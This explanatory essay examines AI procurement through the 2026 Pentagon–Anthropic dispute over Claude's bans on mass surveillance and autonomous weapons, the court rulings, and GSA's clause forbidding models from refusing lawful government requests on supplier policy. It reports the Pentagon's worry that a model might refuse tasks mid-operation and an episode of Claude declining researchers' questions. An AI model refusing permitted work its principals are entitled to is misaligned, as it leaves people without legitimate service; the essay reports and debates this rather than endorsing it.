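Government buyers do not always push for safer products. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to try to remove two limits a supplier had placed on its own model.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these events from the appeal court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept.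 Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials had historically used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

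The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not decide how the armed forces operate. There is a serious democratic argument for this position, since voters can replace a government that uses AI badly but have no say over a company's terms of service. The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon pointed to two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had objected that a possible operation would break its terms.

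Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe and argued that the government was punishing it for saying so in public. When it asked the appeal court to reconsider, it said the decision would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin pointed out that days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology.

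On 25 September an appeal court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a separate procurement law of 2018. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions but held that this law, unlike the one Lin considered, requires no bad motive, because the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

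On 18 November the government urged the full appeal court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

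A hospital that rejects a letter tool because it leaves out allergies is using the same power as a defence department that rejects a model because it won't help with surveillance. The British theory of 2023 assumed that the state would use this power to make products safer, but procurement doesn't guarantee that. The majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as part of the risk, although other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. That reasoning gives companies that want defence contracts a reason to build in fewer refusals, or to make them easy to switch off.

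The dispute also suggests that government buying changed products very little. Anthropic's looser terms for national security customers applied only to them. When the Pentagon, one of the biggest buyers in the world, demanded more and threatened to leave, Anthropic gave up the business and kept both limits.

### The federal clause on AI contracts

On the day of the removal order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government a licence to use any AI system it bought "for any lawful Government purpose", and would have barred the system from refusing work on the basis of the supplier's own policies. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) interpreted this as making the Pentagon's demand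 a standard term for every AI vendor. The draft did not require developers to retrain their models, so a supplier could have complied by changing filters and terms only for the government.

The same nine pages included many of the terms a careful hospital would ask for. The government could run its own tests on the live system at any time. Suppliers had to make reasonable efforts to give it 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. They also had to report security incidents within 72 hours, show the steps and sources behind an answer, and let the buyer take its data elsewhere. If a change weakened the model's safeguards, the supplier had to warn the government within seven days. The supplier also had to promise that its own policies would never cause the model to refuse a lawful request.

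GSA wanted the government to own its data, test what it buys and avoid depending on one vendor. It also wanted factual answers without "ideological dogmas". Companies objected to the clause's breadth, its ban on foreign components and its power to override their commercial terms. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to answer for the developer of the model inside its tool, although it uses that model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. The maker of the letter tool would be in the same position.

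GSA revised the draft in June and pulled back from the broad licence, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After receiving more than 75 comments, it issued a final version on 28 September.

| Term | March draft | Clause in force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI, including AI that contractors use to do the work | Purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
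| Foreign AI | Banned, down to the components | Suppliers must maximise their use of American systems |
| Content of answers | Truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| The government's own tests | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspending the system | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Warning of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days |
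| Conflict with the supplier's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe the changes. Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that some of the companies and experts who had commented were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the final text departs from GSA's ordinary regulations, that GSA can rescind it, and that a formal rule with another round of public comment will follow.

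The safety terms mostly survived the negotiation, but the most aggressive demands did not. Companies resisted the testing rights less than the ban on foreign parts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to secure such rights through contracts. Whether other customers benefit depends on what the government does with its test results. The March draft classed the government's tests and methods as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. If it kept a failed test to itself, a private clinic would benefit only if the developer chose to repair the model for everybody.

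### Conditions under which buying has worked

The Californian cities bought separately, but their demand added up because they all asked for the same standard. GSA has pooled US demand for AI more directly. Since August 2025 federal, state and local bodies have been able to buy ChatGPT and Gemini through its shared purchasing schedule, which also offered Claude until GSA removed it during the Pentagon dispute. GSA advertised lower prices as the advantage in 2025, but pooled buyers could also bargain for test results if they agreed on which ones they wanted. British departments mostly buy AI separately, and each English hospital reviews the same scribe's file on its own.

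Buyers also have to ask for something that an outsider can check. LEED and Cyber Essentials meet that condition, but GSA's "reasonable efforts" wording on accuracy does not, because a supplier and an agency could argue about what is reasonable. For a narrow product, a buyer can set a checkable requirement without waiting for a standards body. A hospital could require no more than one missed allergy in 1,000 letters, for example, and its staff could count the misses. No comparable number exists for a general model that thousands of companies use for different jobs, and until one does, buyers will mostly be limited to demanding documents from its developer.

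Organisations that buy AI lack skilled staff more than they lack money. Most of the banks in the Bank of England's survey don't have a deep technical understanding of the AI they buy, and five of the seven American cities couldn't have built any themselves. UK AISI has people who could test suppliers' claims, but they study the most capable models and don't buy AI. The government could lend a few of them to the departments that write the largest contracts, which would cost little compared with the £120 million the institute has just received.

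The last condition is that the buyer can leave. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove a leading model, but it has other suppliers competing for its work and a budget to pay for the change. Financial firms are less prepared. They described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Their choice of alternatives is also narrow, since the three largest model providers account for 54 percent of the supplier relationships that firms reported. A bank that leaves one of these providers because it gives too little notice of updates may well find similar terms at another.

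A hospital has no contract with any of those three companies, and they would not notice losing its business. Its contract is with the maker of the letter tool, to whom that business matters a great deal. If the hospital tests each new version against its own limit and refuses the ones that fail, the maker has to move to a different model or lose the NHS as a customer. A model developer that loses enough small firms in this way has a commercial reason to fix the fault for everyone.
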